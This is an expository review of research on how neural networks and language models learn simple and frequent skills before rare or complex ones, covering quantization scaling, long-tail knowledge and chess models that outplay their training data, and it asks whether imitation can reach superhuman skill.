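Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. The networks could use the digit's shape, its colour, or a small watermark. Colour was simpler than shape but less reliable, while the watermark was very informative but came in many versions that the network had to memorise. They trained new networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to another. As the account predicts, networks switched to shape with less data when colour was less reliable, and needed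 more data to switch to watermarks when there were more versions. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The agreement is impressive, but it is partly a matter of definition. The researchers estimated $L$ by measuring how many examples a network needed to learn each feature on its own, so "simple" here means "learnable from few examples". The account also concerns dataset size, not the order in which a network learns features during one training run. Finally, the theory considers one feature at a time and predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually.

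If the account also applies to the banded data, enough examples should eventually make the networks stop relying on the noisy simple feature. But when the simple feature is perfect, the complex one can't improve predictions, so no amount of data would justify its added complexity.

### What "easy" has to mean for Lee's argument

A pattern can be easy because it is a simple function of the input, because it is frequent, or because it has few prerequisites. A pattern can be easy in one of these ways and hard in another. A minor politician's birthday is a simple fact but rarely appears in text. Long division appears in many school texts but requires subtraction and multiplication.

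In the deep linear network, all patterns are equally simple and none depends on another, so the order in which the network learns them reflects only their strength. The image experiments and Shah's datasets are about simple functions. None of this work tests whether learning one pattern requires learning another first. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' path-finding experiments, in which models could handle long searches after training on shorter ones but failed when trained directly on long ones.

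Lee's argument requires that the skills he cares about are hard for a network to learn and reduce the prediction loss only slightly. Any mixture of these meanings could be the reason. Expert mathematics plausibly fits, since it is complicated, is rare in web text and has many prerequisites. But what is easy for a network may not be easy for people. The artificial CIFAR-10 images of Belrose and colleagues look nothing like aeroplanes or birds to people, yet networks early in training classify many of them correctly. Nothing in these experiments suggests that learning slows down at human level in particular.

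For his argument, it is enough that networks tend to learn easy things before hard ones, provided that training ends before they reach the hard skills. Even the deep linear network doesn't learn all of the easy things before any of the hard ones, since the weak pattern grows from the beginning and two patterns of similar strength develop almost together.

Learning a pattern late is also different from never learning it. A deep linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns every pattern if it trains for long enough. A network with fewer hidden units than there are patterns learns only the strongest ones, and more training won't add the others, though a larger network would. Lee's claim that imitation usually stops short requires only that some patterns are learned late. His stronger claim, that imitation "cannot" reach superhuman skill, would require patterns that a network never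 learns, however long it trains and however large it is. Shah's networks are the closest to this, and removing the simple feature from the data made them learn the complex ones. Directly rewarding the skill could have the same effect, but only if using the shortcut isn't rewarded too.

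## In what order do language models pick up skills?

Researchers look for simplicity bias in language models by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Few developers publish these, so most of the evidence comes from open model families such as Pythia and Olmo 2, or from models that researchers trained themselves.

### Word statistics

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a model with 124 million parameters five times, each time with new random starting weights and the same text in a different order. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps they mostly wrote coherent sentences, and by the end of training, at one million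 steps, they could write several coherent sentences in a row.

The researchers also tracked the loss on a million tokens that the models had not trained on, and compared the models' predictions with those of n-gram models, which rely on counts of short sequences. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, while a bigram model also uses the token before. The language models were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000. Their similarity to models of two, three, four and five tokens then peaked in that order. The language models learned frequent tokens earlier and better than rare ones, and were less likely to forget them.

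"Forgetting" here means that the loss on a token rises for a long stretch of training, which isn't always a bad sign. A model that goes only by frequency may give a common word a fairly high probability even where the context makes it unlikely. If that word does come next, the loss on it will rise once the model starts to use the context, although its predictions have improved overall. Of 269 tokens that the models forgot badly but predicted very well in the end, 92% had a sudden but temporary rise in loss.

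These rises and falls were similar across the five runs. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run received the text in a different order, so the examples a model happened to see just before a sudden change can't explain it. Chang and colleagues infer that models can learn some things only after they have learned others. But loss can also drop suddenly without such prerequisites, as it does in the deep linear network, where no pattern depends on another.

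The progression from short sequences to longer ones seems very general. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found it in models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, in an analysis covering three architectures, two text collections and 1,418 checkpoints. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. Larger models moved further from the statistics of short sequences during training.

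Most words in ordinary text are fairly predictable from these statistics, but a mathematical proof might depend on a few tokens that are not. Models could therefore match the statistics equally well and still differ greatly in skill.

### Tasks and their parts

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested the order in which models pick up skills more directly, with 91 short tasks. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. The other 38 were composites of simple tasks, such as translating "hello" into French and putting the result in capitals ("BONJOUR").

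Liu and colleagues tested models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training, and counted only exact answers as correct. They defined a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, 80% in the main comparison.

They then ranked the tasks in the order they emerged in each model, and calculated the rank correlation for 45 pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The mean was 0.81, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size, had a correlation of 0.87 even though one trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

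The models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in easy sentences. They then learned to change the case of letters, then to form plurals and other word forms, and then to do tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. They learned multistep arithmetic and many of the composite tasks last, if at all. When calculating the correlations, the researchers ranked all the tasks that a model never learned as tied for last, so the figure of 0.81 also reflects overlap in which tasks the models never learned.

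If skills build on one another, a composite task should not emerge before its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases, counting ties as correct. The other 22 are too many exceptions for a strict rule. In 19 of them, the composite task emerged before one of its parts, and in three, before both. All three involved picking out a first letter. The task design may partly explain this, because the example of the simple version asks for the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composite versions use single words.

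The agreement between models also depends on using a fixed threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached half of its own best score, the mean correlation was 0.53, and at 80% of the best score it was 0.50. For some pairs of models, it was below 0.1. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a weak model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best score on arithmetic problems is 10% reaches half of that at 5%, which may happen very early.

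Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with single tokens. They counted a token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value. By this measure, some very improbable tokens seemed to be among the first learned. In 96% of these cases, the loss never fell more than 5% below chance, so the models had hardly learned these tokens at all.

Lee's argument is about when a model becomes able to do something, so a fixed threshold is the better measure. But different models could agree on this measure simply because the same tasks are hard for all of them, even if no skill has to be learned before another.

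Liu and colleagues also found evidence of structure inside the models. For each task, they extracted a vector that summarises the model's internal activity when it does the task correctly. They then predicted how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using only the learning curves of other tasks and how similar the tasks' vectors were. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. They were much less accurate when the researchers used only the curves of simple tasks, with the average error rising by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps a need to chain operations.

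School mathematics shows a similar progression. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B on problems sorted by American school standards. After 28,000 training steps, the model was best at a kindergarten standard, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it got 37% of these problems right, and two first-grade standards with simple word problems were also among its best. About halfway through training, it began to do well at a sixth-grade standard that includes squares and cubes. That standard was one of only seven that ended above 30% accuracy, so the model's order doesn't quite match a school's. A model can memorise the squares and cubes of small numbers, which may make them easier than topics that schools teach earlier.

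### Learning times of single tokens

Any set of tasks reflects its designers' choices. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, avoided this by following the loss on individual tokens in ordinary text, much as Chang and colleagues did but with larger models. The average loss of a language model falls smoothly during training, roughly as a power law. The loss on a single token usually stays high for a while, drops within a fairly short period and then levels off. Wang and colleagues described this with the curve

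$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \frac{\Delta_i}{1+e^{\lambda_i(a-\tau_i)}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of training steps, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the loss on token $i$ after the drop, $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop and $\lambda_i$ is its steepness. The learning time $\tau_i$ is the step at which half the drop has happened. For example, if the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 1, with a learning time of 40,000 steps and a steepness of 1 per thousand steps, the loss is 5.5 nats at step 37,800 and 1.5 nats at step 42,200.

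The researchers fitted such curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. When they aligned the drops by learning time, the shapes were nearly the same. The model learned many tokens early in training and progressively fewer later, so the learning times had a long tail. From the average shape and the distribution of learning times alone, the researchers could reconstruct how quickly the overall loss fell.

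The same method worked for 50 runs that varied the amount of training text and 60 that varied the size of the model. The largest models had about 6 billion parameters, but they trained on only 10 billion tokens, so no run combined the largest size with the most text.

A smooth loss curve can be the sum of many sudden changes. Late in training, when the loss is falling very slowly, the model may still be learning individual skills quickly, but each one affects few tokens.

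On average, the models learned rare tokens later than common ones, as expected if they learn skills roughly in order of frequency. They also learned tokens later if predicting them required more of the preceding text. They learned books, papers and general web text early, mathematics in the middle, and worked reasoning and code among the last. This is the order Lee's argument requires, although the average for code includes many routine lines.

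Frequency may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with the same number of examples of each. It learned the shortest expressions first and the longest last. However, there are far fewer possible short expressions than long ones, so the model saw each short one more often. The experiment therefore doesn't completely separate the effect of complexity from that of frequency.

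The researchers also used the arithmetic task to test which examples help a model at a given stage of training. They continued training a partly trained model, but replaced 5% of the data with examples that an earlier run had never learned, each given a random wrong answer. The validation loss hardly changed, so the model had apparently been gaining nothing from the correct answers to such examples. It benefited most from extra examples that the earlier run had learned at around the same stage. Shifting 10 percentage points of the data to these examples made training reach a target 2.3 to 5.6 times faster, with the larger gains later in training.

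With ordinary text, the gain was much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated when it learned each of a billion tokens. They scored each text sample by the share of its tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then resumed training from step 2,000 with more high-scoring samples and fewer low-scoring ones. The validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. Another method, which kept adjusting the mixture as training went on, made training about 12% faster.

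These methods make the model learn sooner without a reward, since it still only predicts the next token. But the researchers measured how fast the loss fell, not whether the model got better at any particular skill, and on ordinary text they tested the reweighting only with this small model.

### From shortcuts to the correct method

A model can also answer correctly without learning the skill a task is meant to test. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" The proper way to answer is to recall both areas and compare them. A model could instead choose the country it has seen more often in its training text, which would be France, or always choose the one mentioned first. Choosing the more frequent country is a reasonable guess, because larger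 countries tend to come up more often.

To find out which strategy a model used, the researchers tried to predict its choices from the two countries' frequencies, their order in the question and their true areas. They then left out each in turn. If the predictions got much worse without the frequencies, for instance, the model was probably relying on them.

They first trained models with 163 million parameters on natural text, to which they added different amounts of synthetic sentences that stated correct comparisons. All the models began by choosing the more frequent country. What happened next depended on the share of synthetic sentences in the data:

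| Share of synthetic sentences | After the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | The models chose by position until the end of training |
| 0.1% | The models chose by position, then began using the correct method at around step 2,500 |
| 1% | The models went straight to the correct method, within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase came from how unevenly natural text mentions different countries. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned all countries about equally often, this phase became much weaker and the models learned the correct method sooner. But selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, and the researchers could not rule out that this had some effect.

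They then tested Olmo 2 models trained only on natural text. In all four sizes, the frequency phase came before the position phase. The 32-billion-parameter model began to use the correct method after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models still chose by position at the end of main pretraining.

The largest model went through similar phases on other comparisons, such as the birth years of famous people, although it skipped some phases and did not master every task. At its first available checkpoint, it relied mainly on frequency in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller of two things. The more frequent answer is usually wrong in those nine, so the model was using a shortcut rather than a rough version of the correct method.

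*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found another skill that depended on model size in the same way. Olmo 2 1B and 7B could both copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint tested. The ability to retrieve a label by its class came last. The 7B model could do this with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens, but the 1B model had not learned it after 4 trillion.

### Late or never

The smaller Olmo 2 models never learned the correct way to compare countries during pretraining. The 7B model trained on nearly 4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the 13B model needed to learn it, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The smaller models resemble the deep linear network with too few hidden units. But the larger models did learn the method through imitation, without any reward for correct answers. This result supports Lee's claim that imitation usually stops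 short, but is slight evidence against his stronger claim that it cannot get further.

Seven billion parameters are enough to learn to compare countries. A model about one fortieth of that size learned to do it when 1% of its training text consisted of correct comparisons, at least for questions worded like those it had trained on. Chan and colleagues suggest that a model learns the correct method only when the text contains enough signal for the task relative to the model's capacity. A model trained on natural text also has to use its capacity for everything else in that text, and comparing two countries properly improves its predictions on few passages.

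If so, changing the data could teach a model something it hadn't learned from a much larger amount of text. *How2Everything* (2026) is consistent with this. On its benchmark of how-to instructions, Olmo 2 7B scored 0.09 early in training and 10.43 at the end of main pretraining. Its score rose to 22.29 after a much shorter intermediate stage of token prediction on more carefully chosen text, and to 27.36 after post-training. These scores don't show whether the chosen text was better in general or merely closer to what the benchmark tests.

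None of the tasks in these studies is near the limit of human ability. People can compare countries with an atlas, and one of the three-step arithmetic problems in Liu and colleagues' set is to start with 10, subtract 3 and multiply by 4. The models are also small by current standards. Expert skills may well come later still, but these studies did not measure when models acquire them.

Adding more examples also gets harder for superhuman skills. Chan and colleagues could generate as many correct comparisons of countries' areas as they liked because the areas are known. If no person can do something yet, there may be no correct examples to add.

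## Why does the training loss leave rare skills until late?

The prediction loss is an average over all tokens. A skill therefore lowers it by the share of tokens that require the skill, $p$, times the amount the skill saves on each of them, $\Delta$:

$$\text{value of a skill} = p \times \Delta$$

If a punctuation pattern matters for one token in 1,000 and learning it lowers the loss on that token by 0.1 nats, it lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats per token. A step in advanced proofs might matter for one token in 10 million and lower the loss there by 2 nats, which lowers the average by 0.0000002 nats per token. The punctuation pattern therefore reduces the average loss 500 times as much, even though the proof step helps 20 times as much each time it comes up. The gradient is an average over the same tokens, so a rare skill also contributes little to each update of the weights.

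Such small values are easy to miss in the overall loss, most of which no model can remove, because writers often have several reasonable ways to continue. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, cite a formula fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and 1.61 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.16 nats. Even that small drop equals the combined effect of learning 800,000 skills that each lower the loss as much as the proof step does.

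### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this reasoning into a theory of how the loss falls with more data and larger networks. It has three assumptions:

1. Prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and training learns the most useful ones first.
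3. The frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. If $k$ is a skill's rank, with 1 for the most frequent, predictions use it with frequency $p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, for some $\alpha > 0$.

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one skill, and every skill saves the same amount $\Delta$ when it is used. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills still pays for all the others, so its reducible loss is

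$$L_n - L_\infty = \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; \int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

Now suppose that a model needs to see $\tau$ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of $D$ tokens contains about $Dp_n$ examples of skill $n$, so the last skill learned is the one for which $Dp_n = \tau$. The data required is therefore

$$D = \frac{\tau}{p_n} \propto n^{\alpha+1}$$

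Together, the two results imply that the reducible loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. If every skill also uses the same number of parameters, a network with $N$ parameters can hold a number of skills proportional to $N$, and its reducible loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\tau = 100$, the numbers are:

| Skills learned | Frequency of the last one | Tokens required | Tokens that need a skill not yet learned |
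|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 8.3 million | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 260 million | 0.77% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 83 million | 8.3 billion | 0.24% |

Learning ten times as many skills takes $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times as much data. The 9,000 skills added between the first and second rows improve predictions on less than 2% of tokens.

### Tests on a toy task and a language model

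Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. The network received a string of bits and had to predict whether the sum of three of them was odd or even. There were 500 subtasks, each with its own three bits, and extra bits specified which subtask to do. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$.

The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than the theory predicts. Learning time grew as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$, where $p$ is the subtask's frequency, so a subtask that was ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. The average loss therefore fell faster with training steps than predicted, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29.

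Testing the theory on language models is harder, because nobody has a list of their skills. Michaud and colleagues started with the Pythia models and found that loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of the fit because it did not follow the trend. If this exponent is the theory's $\alpha$, skill frequencies should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.083.

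"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" estimated the frequencies from 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. It grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the assumption that the model uses the same mechanism to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence. On a log-log plot, group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24.

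Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this slope at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with the predicted value but also with many others. When they tried the method on the toy task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The method also covers only skills that a very small model had already learned and that came up often enough to form groups among 10,000 tokens, so it can't measure the frequency of a skill that matters for one token in 10 million.

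The assumption that skills are discrete is also uncertain. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, but acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that all skills are discrete. Liu and colleagues, who tested the order in which models learn 91 tasks, object that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often don't match skills people would recognise.

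The smooth fall in loss doesn't show that models learn discrete skills, because other theories predict it without them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted how the loss would fall with more data on two text collections, with no adjustable parameters. They used only two properties of each collection: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained transformers on random walks through graphs and found power-law improvement even though the data's correlations followed no power law.

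A skill contributes $p \times \Delta$ to the loss whether it improves gradually or all at once. The quantization model adds a specific rate at which training reaches rarer skills, and this claim has the weakest support.

### How much longer rare skills take

The rate depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two tasks like those above, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, and the network made rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

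They explain it with a simple optimiser that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned the common skill, that gradient almost vanishes and the rare skill's gradient determines the signs. The steps are as large as before, so the rare skill takes no longer to learn than the common one did.

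In the resulting Domino model, the time to reach skill $n$ is proportional to $n$ rather than $n^{\alpha+1}$. Learning ten times as many skills would take ten times as many steps, compared with 32 times as many in the example with $\alpha = 0.5$. Adam, the optimiser used in many of these experiments, falls between this rule and plain gradient descent. In tests on the 500-subtask problem, results with the best Adam settings also tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

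The Domino model assumes that each skill is much more frequent than the next and that no effort is wasted. Real training works on one batch of text at a time. A batch of 4 million tokens will usually contain no example of a skill that matters for one token in 10 million, and no optimiser can learn the skill from such a batch. Networks in the Domino model also still learn frequent skills first, so the model changes only how long the rare ones take.

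The order in which a network learns skills depends on their difficulty as well as their frequency. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose that the time to learn a skill is proportional to $\kappa/p$, where $p$ is the skill's frequency and $\kappa$ measures how hard it is given what the network can already do. For example, $x^8$ is much easier to learn for a network that can already square numbers. When they gave a network tasks of equal complexity, it tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

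Minniti and colleagues also studied a transformer that learned to write numbers as English words from only 300 examples. It did worst on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which were rare in the examples. They then wrote a program for the task, trained a separate model to follow the program's steps, and used that model's internal signals as an additional training target. Overall accuracy rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and accuracy on numbers with zeros in the middle rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. With the extra target, the transformer learned a rule that the examples barely showed, without a reward for correct answers. They have not tested their account on natural language or large language models.

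### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal's theory is a more serious challenge to the idea that rare skills must come late. Many rare skills are combinations of common ones, and a model might not have to learn each combination separately. For example, sonnets about tax law are rare, but a model might be able to write one by combining what it learned about sonnets and tax law, which are both common.

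They assume that each passage of text requires a random set of skills, and they test understanding with multiple-choice questions about the passage. Suppose each passage requires five skills and a model fails on 10% of passages. If we join the passages in pairs and count the model as failing on a pair when it fails on either half, it fails on at most 20% of the pairs. Each pair involves ten skills, which can be seen as five random combinations of two.

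By the Chinchilla formula, increasing both the number of parameters and the amount of data tenfold roughly halves the reducible loss. In Arora and Goyal's framework, this means that the larger model fails on about 5% of passages, and therefore on at most 10% of pairs of passages. It then has the same guaranteed competence at combinations of two skills as the smaller model had at single skills. Another tenfold increase in both gives the same guarantee for combinations of four.

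There are too many possible combinations of skills for the model to have seen most of them. With 10,000 basic skills there are around $10^{32}$ ordered combinations of eight, far more than the $10^{13}$ or so tokens in a large training set. If the theory is right, the model must become competent at these combinations without seeing examples of each one.

However, the theory takes the fall in loss as given and doesn't explain how training achieves it. It also assumes that text mixes skills at random, but sonnets and tax law probably appear together less often than they would by chance. More frequent skills still reach a given level of competence sooner. The theory allows for specialised bodies of text, such as mathematics, but Arora and Goyal say that it can't predict how quickly the loss falls within each of them. Predicting when a model reaches expert level in mathematics would require knowing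 that rate.

### Rare facts

Facts are a cleaner test of the effect of frequency, because researchers can count how often a fact appears and most facts can't be worked out from other skills. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000.

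The rare questions do not seem to have been inherently harder, since people given the relevant background text did best on questions with few relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those with few. The document counts are imprecise, since only about 60% of the documents in a manual check contained even part of the information the question required. But the retraining makes it likely that the documents themselves cause the difference in accuracy.

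Accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size. From this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to reach competitive accuracy on the rarest questions. They also expected little improvement from using five times as much data or adding other sources, because facts that were poorly covered in one of the text collections they compared were usually poorly covered in the others.

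Later work supports the effect of frequency but suggests that scale can compensate for more of it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked the titles, authors and other details. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. Among the 16 models in the main analysis, model size and the number of works on a topic explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama models' scores rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size, while across model families, scores were about 0.08 higher on topics with ten times as many works. By these figures, a model ten times larger makes up for a topic having several hundred times fewer works. But additional works on a topic add new facts as well as repeating old ones, so the comparison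 probably understates how much repeating a single fact helps.

More text also helps models learn rare words that appear no more often in it. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compared models trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and found that the models with more text did better on rare words that appeared equally often in both training sets. The number of examples a model needs, $\tau$ in the quantization model, is therefore not fixed, and seems to fall as the model learns more about the rest of the language.

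Chan and colleagues found that models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from natural text, so they added synthetic sentences in their study of country comparisons. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on infrequent knowledge persist. Kandpal and colleagues found it promising to have models look up rare facts in documents, but a model can't look up how to do research mathematics in the same way.

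### Whether more scale reaches rare skills anyway

The main objection to Lee's argument is that larger models trained on more text will eventually learn the rare skills without any change of objective. This is true in the quantization model, where a network with enough data and parameters learns every skill in the sequence. Current training runs are already long enough to reach quite rare skills. In 12.5 trillion tokens, the size of Motif 3's training run, a skill that matters for one token in 10 million comes up 1.25 million times. If the proof step described at the start of this section is no rarer than that, a large model would probably learn it.

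A skill that matters for one token in a trillion would come up only about 12 times in 12 trillion tokens. Whether a model learns expert skills by imitation therefore depends on how rare those skills are, which none of these studies measured. Michaud and colleagues suggest that measuring this would let researchers forecast when a model will gain an ability.

The amount of data needed to go further is also uncertain. The exponent of 0.083 from the Pythia models implies that learning ten times as many skills takes about 12 times as much data. With the Chinchilla exponent for model size, 0.34, it takes about 22 times as much. Even by the lower estimate, 12.5 trillion tokens would become 150 trillion.

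Developers may not find that much new text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that computing power for training is growing faster than the supply of natural language, so developers will increasingly train larger models on the same text several times. In their experiments, having less text hurt larger models more, so size did not make up for the shortage. Hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters and their largest text collection had 400 million tokens, so the numbers may differ at the scale of current models.

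If no text demonstrates a skill, $p$ is zero and no amount of data gives the model $\tau$ examples. According to Arora and Goyal's theory, the model could still learn the skill if it is a combination of others that the text does demonstrate. Learning a skill that the text's writers lacked can also lower the loss, as with the list of primes. Otherwise, learning the skill doesn't lower the loss.

Training directly on a skill raises $p$. If one token in 100 requires the proof step in a collection of mathematics problems, learning the step lowers the average loss 100,000 times as much there as in text where one token in 10 million requires it. The same is true if the model only imitates worked solutions to those problems. For skills that people have demonstrated, this arithmetic is therefore a reason to choose the training data, with or without a reward. A reward matters more when there are no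 good demonstrations to choose.

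## Can a model that only imitates outperform the people it imitates?

A chess model trained only on weak players' games can become stronger than any of those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with about 50 million parameters, which they call ChessFormers, to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. (On such scales, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 76% on average.) The models received no ratings, no reward for winning and no view of the board, so they had to infer the pieces' positions from the list of moves.

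Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts. When the models nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, those with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed it.

The result depends on the sampling temperature $\tau$, which controls how strongly a program favours the likeliest option. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

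$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays them at those rates. At 0.5, it plays the first move 66% of the time, and at 0.1, more than 99% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the ratings exceeded the caps only at low temperatures. They also had Stockfish judge the moves that the model with a cap of 1000 would choose in positions from 100 of its games:

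| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came mostly from a small share of positions. In some of these, the chance of winning rose by more than five points. A weak player may play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can raise a rating a lot.

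### Majority votes and shared errors

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator could not have done this. Suppose $k$ players are equally likely to have produced the move in any position, and $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves. The perfect imitator $\hat f$ plays each move as often as the players do between them, so

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

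An average can't be higher than the highest value in it. But at a low temperature, the program plays the move the players favour most, which amounts to a majority vote.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the individual voters. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right with probability $0.6^3 + 3(0.6^2)(0.4)$, or 64.8%. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time. Majority voting can also improve on a single player whose errors are random, like the player in the earlier example who blundered 30% of the time.

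Majority voting doesn't help if the judges share their errors. If the same 40% of questions mislead all 101 judges, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Favouring the most common choice can even make play worse. In a position where 60% of players fall for the same trap, a program that samples at a temperature of 1 avoids the trap 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most likely move falls for it every time.

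Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of diversity explains why the model with a cap of 1500 gained too little. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that players' choices varied less in the games with higher caps, looking at positions that came up more than 100 times. This fits the explanation, but it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

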